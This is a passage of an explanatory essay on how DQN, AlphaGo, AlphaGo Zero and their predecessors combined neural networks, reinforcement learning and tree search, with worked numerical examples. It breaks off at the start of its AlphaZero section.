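# Transformers and AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning: two past breakthroughs and what they suggest about the next

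## Deep learning and reinforcement learning before AlphaGo

Deep learning and reinforcement learning are two branches of machine learning, the part of AI in which programs improve from data or experience instead of following rules written by a programmer. Deep learning trains large neural networks. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, receiving numerical rewards for its actions and becoming more likely to repeat rewarded behaviour. Two advances from these branches shaped today's most capable AI systems. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, combined deep networks with reinforcement learning and search to beat one of the strongest human players of the board game Go. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind large language models.

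Both advances figure in arguments about whether general AI needs another breakthrough. General AI (AGI) here means a system that performs at least as well as a typical human on a very broad range of cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses the same threshold, but some writers set a much higher one, which changes any forecast. AlphaGo was strong but does not qualify, because it played only one game. A breakthrough here means a new method that makes possible what existing methods had failed to do with the data and computers of the day. This definition excludes small improvements, although Genewein and colleagues credit these, more than the few breakthroughs like the transformer, with most of the past decade's gains in algorithmic efficiency.

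### Neural networks and language models

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Its inputs are numbers that represent, for instance, the brightness of pixels or the positions of pieces on a board. The network consists of layers of units, and a "deep" network has several layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) notes that theorists have proved that a large enough nonlinear network can approximate practically any function.

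Training is the search for good weights. A loss function turns the network's errors on a set of examples into one number, such as the average squared gap between its outputs and the right answers. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the only weight, w, is 5 and the loss is (w − 3)². The slope is 4, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight moves to 4.6, and further steps bring it closer to 3. Training a real network adjusts millions or billions of weights at once, usually on a small random batch of examples at each step. Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the best possible weights, but the ones it finds are often good enough.

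Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. It rises with the size of the network and the number of examples, so doubling both roughly quadruples it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. They attribute this to hardware that delivers about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year and to spending that grows about 2.5-fold a year.

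A language model is a network that predicts text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives the tokens so far and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is the next token in the text.

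By the mid-2010s the standard network for this work was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. It reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-length list of numbers, its memory of everything so far. In the common version, each token changes a memory value c like this:

c(new) = f × c(old) + i × g

Here g is candidate new content, which the network computes from the current token and its own previous output. The factors f and i are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes for every token. f sets how much of the old memory is kept, and i sets how much new content is added. A third gate controls how much of the memory reaches the output, from which the network predicts the next token. If f stays at 0.99, 37% of a stored value remains after a hundred tokens, but if f stays at 0.5, less than 0.1% remains after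 ten. The network also has to process tokens in order, so it cannot process the hundredth before the ninety-ninth. The transformer later removed this restriction by using attention, which lets each position draw on other positions directly.

### States, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards rather than from examples of correct answers. The agent starts in a state s, such as a position on a board, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. Its policy gives the probability of each possible action in each state. Learning is difficult because a reward may arrive only after a long sequence of actions, and the agent must work out which of them contributed to it.

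The goal is to maximise the return, the sum of future rewards. Most methods discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 once for each step after the first. If γ = 0.9 and the next three rewards are 0, 0 and 10, the discounted return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. A reward of 10 on the first step would count in full.

A value function estimates the expected return from a given state. In a board game where a win earns 1, a loss earns 0 and γ is 1, the expected return is the chance of winning. The action-value function, Q(s,a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. An agent with an accurate Q doesn't need to plan ahead, since it can pick the action with the highest value.

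### TD-Gammon

Neural networks and reinforcement learning had been combined once before with striking success. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a program that taught itself backgammon. Each turn has 21 possible dice combinations, and each combination allows about 20 legal moves, so the deep search that worked for chess was impractical and the program had to judge positions well. Tesauro used a small network to estimate the likely outcome from each position. The program learned through self-play, with the network choosing the moves for both sides. After each move the learning rule shifted the earlier estimate towards the later one, and at the end of the game it shifted the last estimate towards the actual result. For example, if the network estimated a 60% chance of winning from one position and 70% from the next, the first estimate was probably too low, so the rule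 raised it.

The weights started out random, so early play was random too, and games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. Yet after 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units (units between input and output), given only the raw board, reached a strong intermediate level. That equalled Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. A later version combined self-play with Neurogammon's hand-designed features and a short look-ahead search. At the 1992 World Cup of Backgammon, it played 38 exhibition games against top players and lost by only 7 points in total.

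*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) reports that attempts to repeat the backgammon success in chess, Go and checkers went less well. Many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a program into varied positions. Others showed that value learning with nonlinear functions such as neural networks could diverge, meaning that its estimates never settled. Most of the field turned to linear functions, which are safer but much less expressive. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on the methods behind AlphaGo, notes that games researchers widely thought neural networks were too slow and too inaccurate to be useful.

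### The deep Q-network

DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, changed that view. It was the first combination of deep learning and reinforcement learning to attract wide notice, initially in the 2013 preprint and then in *Nature* in February 2015. The task was to play Atari 2600 video games using only the screen image and the score. The network took in the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and gave a Q value for each of the game's 4 to 18 available joystick actions. The *Nature* version had about 1.7 million weights, calculated from its layer sizes. The agent usually took the action with the highest Q value, but with a small probability it acted at random so that it would keep exploring.

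Training pulled Q(s,a) towards a target:

r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state. Suppose the network's estimate of an action's value is 2, the action earns 1 point, and the best next action has an estimated value of 3. With DQN's discount factor γ of 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97. The estimate of 2 is below the target, so gradient descent on the squared difference between the two raises it.

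In their *Nature* paper, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues explain why naive training on this target is unstable. Consecutive screens are nearly identical, so the network trains for long stretches on one kind of situation. The agent's behaviour also determines its training data. If a slight change in Q makes "left" the highest-valued action, the next examples come mostly from the left of the screen. Worse, the same weights produce both the estimate and the target. An update that raises Q(s,a) often raises Q(s′,a′) too, so the target moves up as the estimate approaches it, and the values may oscillate or diverge.

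Experience replay addresses the problem with the data. The program stores the latest million transitions (s, a, r, s′) and trains on random batches of 32. Each batch therefore mixes transitions from many games and many past policies, and one transition can be used in several updates. Old data does no harm in principle, because the target is computed from the best next action, whatever the agent actually did next.

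The *Nature* version added a second remedy to the 2013 algorithm, to deal with the moving target. A separate copy of the network computes the targets, and the program updates this copy only every 10,000 steps. Between updates, the weights that produce the targets are fixed, so training is close to ordinary fitting to known answers. Mnih and colleagues trained agents with every combination of replay and the separate network switched on and off, and performance suffered without them. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance deteriorated severely when the team disabled replay.

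The 2013 agent played seven games, beat earlier learning methods on six and surpassed a human expert on three. The 2015 experiment covered 49 games, with the same architecture, algorithm and settings throughout. The team trained a fresh network for each game, though, so the generality lay in the method; no single network could play all 49. For comparison a professional games tester played each game after about two hours of practice. Scores went onto a scale where random play is 0% and the tester 100%:

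100 × (agent − random) / (tester − random)

DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 games and scored above 75% on 29, the threshold that the *Nature* paper treats as broadly comparable with a human. The raw scores that *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reprints put it ahead of the tester outright on 23. The spread was enormous:

| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | DQN on the human scale |
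|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 132% |
| Q*bert | 163.9 | 13,455.0 | 10,595.8 | 78% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 15,693.4 | 2,311.0 | 13% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,366.7 | 0 | 0% |

In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the agent found the best strategy by itself, which was to dig a tunnel at the side and send the ball behind the wall.

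It trained on about 38 days of game time for each game, over 400 times the tester's two hours of practice. Training took roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ operations per game, estimated from the layer sizes and batch settings.

Whether DQN played at a human level also depended on the test conditions. Atari games are largely deterministic, so an agent that always starts from the same point could memorise a sequence of button presses. The *Nature* team varied the opening slightly by having the agent do nothing for a random number of frames. A harder test starts the agent from 100 situations taken from a human expert's games. There, DQN's median score was 47.5% of the human score, compared with 93.5% in the original test. The harder test also allowed 30 minutes of play instead of five, so memorised openings may not explain the whole gap.

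*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* also identified a flaw in the update target. Taking the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to select an action whose estimate the noise has inflated. If 18 actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the maximum exceeds the true value by 17/19 on average, or about 0.89. To correct this, one network chose the next action and the other supplied its value, which raised the median in the original test to 114.7%.

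### Montezuma's Revenge

No such repair helped with Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a pyramid of rooms. The first points come from a key in the first room. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the steps to reach it: climb down a ladder, jump to a pole, jump to a platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder. The player loses a life after a fall or a collision. As long as every reward in the replay memory is zero, the update target consists only of the network's own discounted estimates, so training provides no basis for favoring one action over another.

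Random exploration rarely finds a reward that requires a long, precise sequence of actions, because the expected search time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) estimates that uniformly random play in that game earns a reward about once in half a million steps. DQN acted largely at random only during its first million frames. At that rate, it would find one or two rewards at best in this phase, among a million stored transitions. Afterwards, it chose nine in ten actions using Q values that training had barely improved.

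The methods that made progress changed where the agent started or what it was rewarded for. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, began training from points that human players had reached. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. After 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms, while an agent without it had visited two. DQN therefore worked in games where random play found some reward to learn from. Two-player board games provide such a reward because even a game between two weak players produces a winner.

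Research on game-playing agents in these years was largely separate from research on language models and made almost no use of them. Game-playing agents learned from simulators, which produce new experience and a score for as long as they run, while language models learned to predict the next token in stored text. Plaat gives whole chapters to planning, sampling, function approximation and self-play, but none to language. Some research did combine games and language. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gave an agent written instructions for getting through the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, with extra reward for following them. A standard agent without instructions still scored zero after more than 200 million frames, while the instructed agent averaged 400 points before its instructions ran out.

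## AlphaGo, 2016: neural networks guiding search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a group that the opponent surrounds comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Choosing a move is hard for a program because the move's consequences may appear a hundred moves later.

### Why Go resisted earlier programs

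In principle, a program could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to its end. If each position offers b legal moves and a game lasts d moves, there are about bᵈ lines to follow. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the *Nature* paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives b as about 35 and d as about 80 for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. That makes roughly 10¹²⁴ lines in chess and 10³⁶⁰ in Go, too many for any computer to search.

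Chess programs got round this by stopping each line after some number of moves and scoring the position with a formula. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used a formula its designers had written by hand. A crude formula can just add up the values of the pieces, because a queen is nearly always worth more than a knight. But all stones in Go are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which a fight on the other side of the board can decide. The mathematician I. J. Good foresaw the problem in 1965, when he wrote that the principles of Go were "more qualitative and mysterious" than those of chess. Search with a scoring formula produced superhuman programs for chess, checkers and Othello, but it never worked well for Go.

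### Monte Carlo tree search

A finished game of Go, unlike a half-played one, is easy to score. A program can therefore evaluate a position by playing it out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves and averaging the results. Each playout is called a rollout. If Black wins 60 of 100 rollouts from a position, it is probably good for Black. By 2003, programs using this method alone had reached a weak amateur level.

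In 2006 Rémi Coulom, and separately Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, published versions of Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the results of earlier rollouts to decide where the next one should start. The program keeps a tree of positions, with the current one at the root and a branch for each move. In each simulation it follows a path down the tree, favouring moves that have done well but sometimes trying less-explored ones. It then plays a rollout from the end of that path and updates the average result of every move along it. Promising lines get more simulations, so the program examines them more deeply. With unlimited simulations, the choice of move converges to perfect play.

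Monte Carlo tree search made Go programs much stronger. Amateur players rise through kyu grades, which count down, and then dan grades, which count up. Professionals have a separate dan scale that ends at 9. GnuGo, the leading open-source program of the older type, reached 5 kyu on the KGS online server, while two commercial programs that used the new method, Crazy Stone and Zen, reached 6 dan. They could also beat 9-dan professionals when given a large head start. Zen beat Masaki Takemiya twice in 2012, once with five extra stones and once with four, and Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida with four in 2013. No program had beaten a professional on the full board without a head start.

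Two weaknesses limited these programs. Rollouts often gave a wrong estimate of a position because their moves were chosen quickly and were often poor, so a group that a competent player would save might die in most rollouts. The programs also had to narrow 250 legal moves to a few worth examining. Programmers had trained models to predict expert moves for this purpose, but the models were shallow and used little information beyond local patterns of stones.

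### Four learned components

AlphaGo kept the tree search and used deep networks to address both weaknesses. DeepMind trained the first, a policy network, to imitate people by predicting their moves in 28.4 million positions from 160,000 KGS games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan. The team kept another million positions for testing. Like DQN, the network was convolutional. It applied the same weights to every small patch of the board, so a pattern learned in one corner carried over to the others. It had 13 layers and gave a probability for every legal move. Besides the positions of the stones, its input of 48 numbers per intersection included how many empty points adjoined a group and whether a move would win a ladder, a zigzag chase that can cross the whole board.

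The most accurate version predicted 57.0% of expert moves in positions it had not trained on, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier work. It did this by averaging its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds per position. In matches, AlphaGo used a smaller network that predicted 55.4% and took 5 milliseconds. When both were tested inside the search, the slower network won only 5% of games against the smaller one because it didn't have time to examine enough positions.

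The team then copied the policy network and improved the copy by reinforcement learning. It played 1.28 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, because training against only the latest version might have taught it to beat one particular opponent. A win counted as z = +1 and a loss as z = −1. After each batch of 128 games, the training program changed the weights ρ in proportion to:

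z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

Here p(a|s) is the probability the network gave to move a, which it played in position s. The derivative points in the direction that makes this move more likely. After a win, the update makes every move the network played more likely, and after a loss it makes them all less likely. Bad moves in won games therefore become more likely too, but good moves occur more often in wins, so the errors average out over enough games. One day of this training on 50 GPUs (graphics processors, chips that do many calculations in parallel) produced a network that beat the original in over 80% of games. Without any search, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, a 2-dan program that ran 100,000 simulations for each move. The best earlier network trained only on human games had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

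The third component, the value network, estimates who will win from a given position. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, and a network trained on the KGS games memorised the results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DQN had faced a similar problem, because its consecutive screens were nearly identical. The team therefore generated some 30 million new games and took one position from each. The imitation network played the opening up to a randomly chosen point, the program made one random legal move to add variety, and the self-play network finished the game for both sides. The training example was the position after the random move, labelled with the eventual winner. With this data the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network was hardly memorising. Silver and colleagues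 found that one evaluation was nearly as accurate as rollouts played by the self-play network and used 15,000 times less computation.

AlphaGo still needed fast rollouts, and a fourth, much simpler model chose the moves in them. It used small patterns of stones and predicted only 24.2% of expert moves, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, compared with about 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

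### How the search chose a move

For each move a from position s, the search tree stores three numbers. P is the probability from the policy network, N counts the simulations that have passed through the move, and Q is their average result, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. At every step down the tree, the program takes the move with the highest value of:

Q + c × P × √ΣN / (1 + N)

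ΣN is the total number of simulations that have passed through any move from that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves to which the policy network gives a higher probability. The bonus shrinks each time the program tries the move and grows slowly while it tries others, so the policy network influences the choice of moves most at the start, and the search results matter more later.

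When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position in two ways and mixes them:

V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

The value network computes v, a single rollout produces z, and DeepMind weighted them equally by setting λ to 0.5. The program updates the average for each move on the path to include V. Once simulations have passed through a move more than about 40 times, the program adds the resulting position to the tree, and the policy network assigns probabilities to the replies.

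Suppose, for example, that the policy network gives move A a probability of 0.6, move B 0.3 and move C 0.1. Suppose also that c is 1, an untried move's Q is 0, and ties go to the move with the highest probability. (DeepMind used c = 5, which spreads the first few simulations more widely.) All the scores are zero in the first simulation, so the program tries A. If the value network rates the resulting position 0.6 but the rollout ends in a loss, which counts as −1, the result is the average of the two, −0.2. This result and the next five are invented.

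| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | B | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.14 | B | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.17 | B | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | A | 0.0 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.22 | B | 0.4 |

In the fourth row, for instance, B has two earlier results that average 0.3. Three simulations have run, so its bonus is 0.3 × √3 / (1 + 2) = 0.17, and its score is 0.47. By the fifth simulation, a poor result has lowered B's average to 0.2 and A's bonus has grown, so the program tries A again. After six simulations, B has four visits and A has two. C has none yet, but its bonus keeps rising, so the program will eventually try it.

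When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the most visited move, here B, rather than the one with the highest average, because one lucky result can inflate the average of a move with few visits. It resigns when even its best move has a Q below −0.8, which corresponds to an estimated 10% chance of winning.

### Results against programs and Fan Hui

AlphaGo, running on a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, won 494 of 495 games against Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi and two weaker programs, with five seconds per move. When its opponents were given four free moves at the start, AlphaGo still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen. A version spread over many machines, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, beat the single-machine version in 77% of games.

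This larger version played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, in October 2015. It won all five formal games, a result that researchers had thought was at least a decade away. Fan also played five faster, informal games and won two. The two sides had agreed beforehand to count only the formal games, but the full record of 8–2 better reflects the difference in strength.

AlphaGo had more hardware than its rivals, which helped, but it was stronger than the best earlier program even with one GPU and less time per move. Crazy Stone ran on 32 CPUs and Zen on 8, and neither used GPUs. Silver and colleagues measured strength on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games, and anchored the scale to Fan's rating of 2,908. Crazy Stone scored 1,929. AlphaGo scored 2,181 with a single GPU and two seconds per move, and 2,890 with eight GPUs. Moving from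 eight GPUs to 176, with 25 times as many CPUs, added only another 250 points.

### What each part contributed

The team also switched off parts of AlphaGo on the same machine and had the resulting versions play in a tournament. Versions without the policy network took their move probabilities from a simple pattern-matching model.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
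| Policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Value network | 1,655 |
| Policy network, without any search | 1,517 |
| Rollouts | 1,457 |

With rollouts alone, the program was an ordinary Monte Carlo tree search and weaker than Crazy Stone. Adding the two networks raised its rating by 1,433 Elo points on the same machine. Because the computers and the human games were the same with and without the networks, this is good evidence that AlphaGo counts as a breakthrough in the sense used here. Most of the techniques already existed. Other groups had trained networks to predict expert moves, and in the 1990s TD-Gammon had combined a value network learned from self-play with a short search. AlphaGo successfully combined these techniques in Go, where each had fallen well short of professional play.

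Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's Elo rating the most, by 813 points. Removing rollouts lowered it by 713 and removing the value network by 474, so the older method of judging positions, playing games out, still contributed more to its strength than the value network did. The two methods made different errors, because the value network approximated the outcome of strong play, while rollouts gave an exact score for weak play. The version with both won 95% of its games against the version with only rollouts and 99% against the version with only the value network.

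The policy network in this table is the one trained to imitate people. When DeepMind used the self-play version in the search instead, AlphaGo played worse, even though that version beat the imitation network in four games out of five in direct play. Silver and colleagues presume, without reporting a test, that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. This explanation fits the selection rule. Suppose the program has run 100 simulations from a position without trying the best move. With c = 5, a probability of 0.2 gives that move a bonus of 10, far more than any difference in Q, so the program would have tried it long before. A probability of 0.001 gives a bonus of only 0.05, and the program may keep not trying it.

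Reinforcement learning therefore contributed to the matches through the value network, which was trained on games that the self-play network had finished. If all of the value network's training counts as reinforcement learning, as it does in the *Nature* paper, the contribution was about 474 points. But a value network could also have learned from games between copies of the imitation network. DeepMind tried this and found that it worked less well, without publishing the difference. That difference is the gain from improving the policy by trial and error, and it is presumably smaller than 474 points. AlphaGo in 2016 relied more on human games than its reputation as a self-taught program suggests, though DeepMind stopped using them the following year in AlphaGo Zero.

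### The match against Lee Sedol

Fan Hui ranked 633rd in the world at the time of his match. Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional from South Korea, had won 18 international titles and expected to win easily. He and AlphaGo played five games in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. Each side had two hours per game, and then up to a minute per move. AlphaGo won the first three games and the fifth, and Lee won the fourth.

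The program had improved a great deal in five months. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues later rated the version that played Lee at 3,739 and the version that played Fan at 3,144. That gap means the newer version should win about 97% of games between them. It ran on 48 TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks, according to the same paper. Press reports during the match had listed 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, the largest set-up in the *Nature* paper's hardware tests.

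AlphaGo's 4–1 win proved that a program could beat one of the best players alive under tournament conditions, which no program had come close to doing before. But five games are too few to prove by themselves that AlphaGo was the stronger player, because a 95% confidence interval for its true winning rate runs from about 38% to 96%.

### Move 37

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, placing its stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth. A shoulder hit is a normal way to press an opponent's stone towards the edge, but professionals rarely play one on the fifth line because it lets the opponent take a wide strip of territory along the edge. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake. Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional commentating on the match, called it creative and unique. Lee took unusually long to answer.

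In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), written for the match's tenth anniversary, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and still runs it, calls the move decisive. He argues that the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it about a hundred moves later, and that the move proved the system could go beyond copying experts. An Younggil, an 8-dan professional who analysed the game soon after it ended, also admired the move, but he thought Lee's answer was "exquisite" and that the lead changed hands several times before the endgame. Lee said that he never felt ahead. Another 174 moves followed, so it's hard to say how much the move contributed to the win.

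The claim about going beyond imitation is better supported, and the selection rule shows how it could happen. Suppose the policy network, which had learned only from human games, gave a move a probability of 1 in 10,000. With c = 5, the bonus for that move would be 0.05 after 10,000 simulations and 0.5 after a million. In an even position, where the leading moves have a Q near zero, 0.05 could be enough for the program to try it. If the value network and the rollouts then gave good results, Q would rise and the program would keep returning to the move, even if a human player was unlikely to choose it. The value network had learned from self-play, so its estimates did not depend on what people usually did in such positions.

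Move 37 has a strong claim to being creative if a creative move is one that is good and new to experts. But AlphaGo found it by searching among at most 361 points, under fixed rules and with an exact test of success, and people had chosen the game and the goal. Its training rewarded only winning, regardless of style or margin, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. This is why some of its moves after Move 37 looked slack to commentators. Hassabis himself concedes that true invention would mean coming up with a game as deep and elegant as Go, and that AlphaGo could not have started on that problem.

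### The loss of game four

AlphaGo was ahead in the fourth game when Lee, playing White, played brilliantly in the centre of the board at move 78. The program answered badly, its position collapsed, and it resigned after move 180.

Aja Huang, a lead developer of AlphaGo who had placed its stones on the board during the match, explained the failure in a talk that June. The networks had not rated Lee's move as likely, and after he played it they did not guide the search to the right reply. Here the same selection rule had the opposite result. The program uses the same formula to search Lee's possible replies as it does for its own moves, but a reply deeper in the tree gets far fewer simulations. If the position before the reply has had only 100 simulations, a reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets a bonus of 0.005, and the program will almost certainly not look at it. The search can look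 deeply into likely moves only by neglecting moves that seem unlikely.

The team traced the weakness and corrected it, so that AlphaGo would have kept its lead after move 78. But correcting one known failure couldn't show how many similar ones remained, and neither could the earlier tests. AlphaGo's record of 494 wins in 495 games against other programs reflects its average strength in the positions those programs tend to produce, while a strong human opponent looks for positions where it is weak. Lee found one in the fourth game, and his win was the only defeat in the 74 official games that AlphaGo's successive versions played.

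## AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero, 2017 to 2020: learning without human games

The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol already depended less on human games than the one that beat Fan Hui. DeepMind had trained the newer version's value network on fast games that the full program, including search, played against itself, and had repeated this several times as the program improved. Over the next few years, DeepMind built three successors, each without something that earlier versions had needed.

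| Program | Learned from human games | Used methods specific to Go | Used the rules inside its search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | A few | Yes |
| AlphaZero (2017) | No | No | Yes |
| MuZero (2019) | No | No | No |

### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and learned only from games against itself. Its design was also simpler than AlphaGo's. Its only input was the stones on the board, one network replaced the separate policy and value networks, and it used no rollouts (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). The network takes a position and outputs a probability for every move, p, and an estimate of the result, v, which ranges from −1 to +1 as in AlphaGo.

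The program trained by playing against itself. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulations of tree search, with the same kind of selection rule as AlphaGo. The visit counts gave a second set of move probabilities, π, so a move with 800 of the 1,600 visits got 0.5. When the game ended, the rules determined the winner, z. The training program then adjusted the network to move p towards π and v towards z, and the adjusted network guided the search in later games.

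The loop works because π is usually better than p. The network produces p in one pass, without looking ahead, while the search examines the positions a move leads to and shifts its visits away from moves that turn out badly. Training on π builds some of this look-ahead into the network. The next search then starts with better probabilities and evaluations, so its 1,600 simulations produce stronger moves. Researchers call such a step policy improvement. The result z keeps the loop tied to the actual game because it comes from the rules, not the network's estimates.

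AlphaGo's self-play training in 2016 had used only the result of each game. The new loop gave each position its own target, so the network received a separate correction for every move in a game.

The training program minimised this loss, in which θ stands for the network's weights:

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Suppose a position has three moves, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and that v is 0.2. The search visits the moves 1,120, 400 and 80 times, so π is 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The player to move goes on to win, so z is 1. (These numbers are invented.)

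The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and it shrinks as v rises towards 1. One game is weak evidence about a position, but over many similar positions v settles near the average result.

The second term multiplies the logarithm of each network probability by the matching search probability, sums the products and reverses the sign. In this example it is −(0.70 ln 0.4 + 0.25 ln 0.4 + 0.05 ln 0.2) = 0.95. A language model's loss has the same form, except that a single correct token replaces π. The term is lowest, at 0.75, when p equals π, so gradient descent raises the first move's probability from 0.4 towards 0.7 and lowers the other two.

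The third term adds up the squares of all the weights and multiplies the sum by c, which DeepMind set to 0.0001. If the sum were 1,000, the term would be 0.1 and the whole loss 1.69. This term discourages large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games.

This loop could settle into a narrow style of play, because the search rarely tries moves to which the network gives a low probability. The program therefore mixed random noise into the probabilities at the current position, with a weight of 25%. For the first 30 moves of each game, it also chose moves in proportion to how often the search had visited them, instead of always playing the most visited one. A new network started generating games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the best network so far.

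### What dropping human games contributed

The first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. AlphaGo Zero overtook the Lee Sedol version after 36 hours. After 72 hours the two programs played 100 games under the time limits of the Seoul match, and AlphaGo Zero won them all. It used 4 TPUs, while its opponent used 48. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the Lee Sedol version.

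The 40-day network rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without any search. That is only slightly below the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which ran a full search on 176 GPUs, and far above the 1,517 of AlphaGo's original policy network. Training had made the network itself strong at Go, but search still added 2,130 points.

Much of the improvement behind the 100–0 score came from changes other than dropping human games. Silver and colleagues compared network designs on a fixed set of games and found that a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, raised the rating by over 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks raised it by about 600 more. AlphaGo Master, an intermediate program, beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. It had the new network and training loop, but it started from human games and kept the hand-made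 inputs and rollouts. Its rating was 4,858, about three-quarters of the way from the Lee Sedol version to AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11, so learning from scratch did not make the final program weaker and may have made it slightly stronger.

The evidence against pure imitation is stronger. DeepMind trained the same kind of network to copy human experts. That network predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero played better within 24 hours of training. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later played previously unknown variations more often. It learned ladders late, although human beginners learn them early.

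AlphaGo Zero's three days of training later came up in a dispute over whether AI progress could be sudden, but that figure measures elapsed time, not computation. Playing 4.9 million games in three days means finishing about 19 every second. If a game takes 200 moves at 0.4 seconds each, about 1,500 games must have been running at once. AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs to play matches, but training needed far more.

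### AlphaZero: chess and shogi

AlphaGo Zero still relied on the fact that Go's rules stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected, which turned each training position into eight. Chess has no such symmetry, since pawns move in only one direction. Chess games can also end in a draw, and long-range moves, such as a queen crossing the whole board, suit a convolutional network less well than the local fights of Go.

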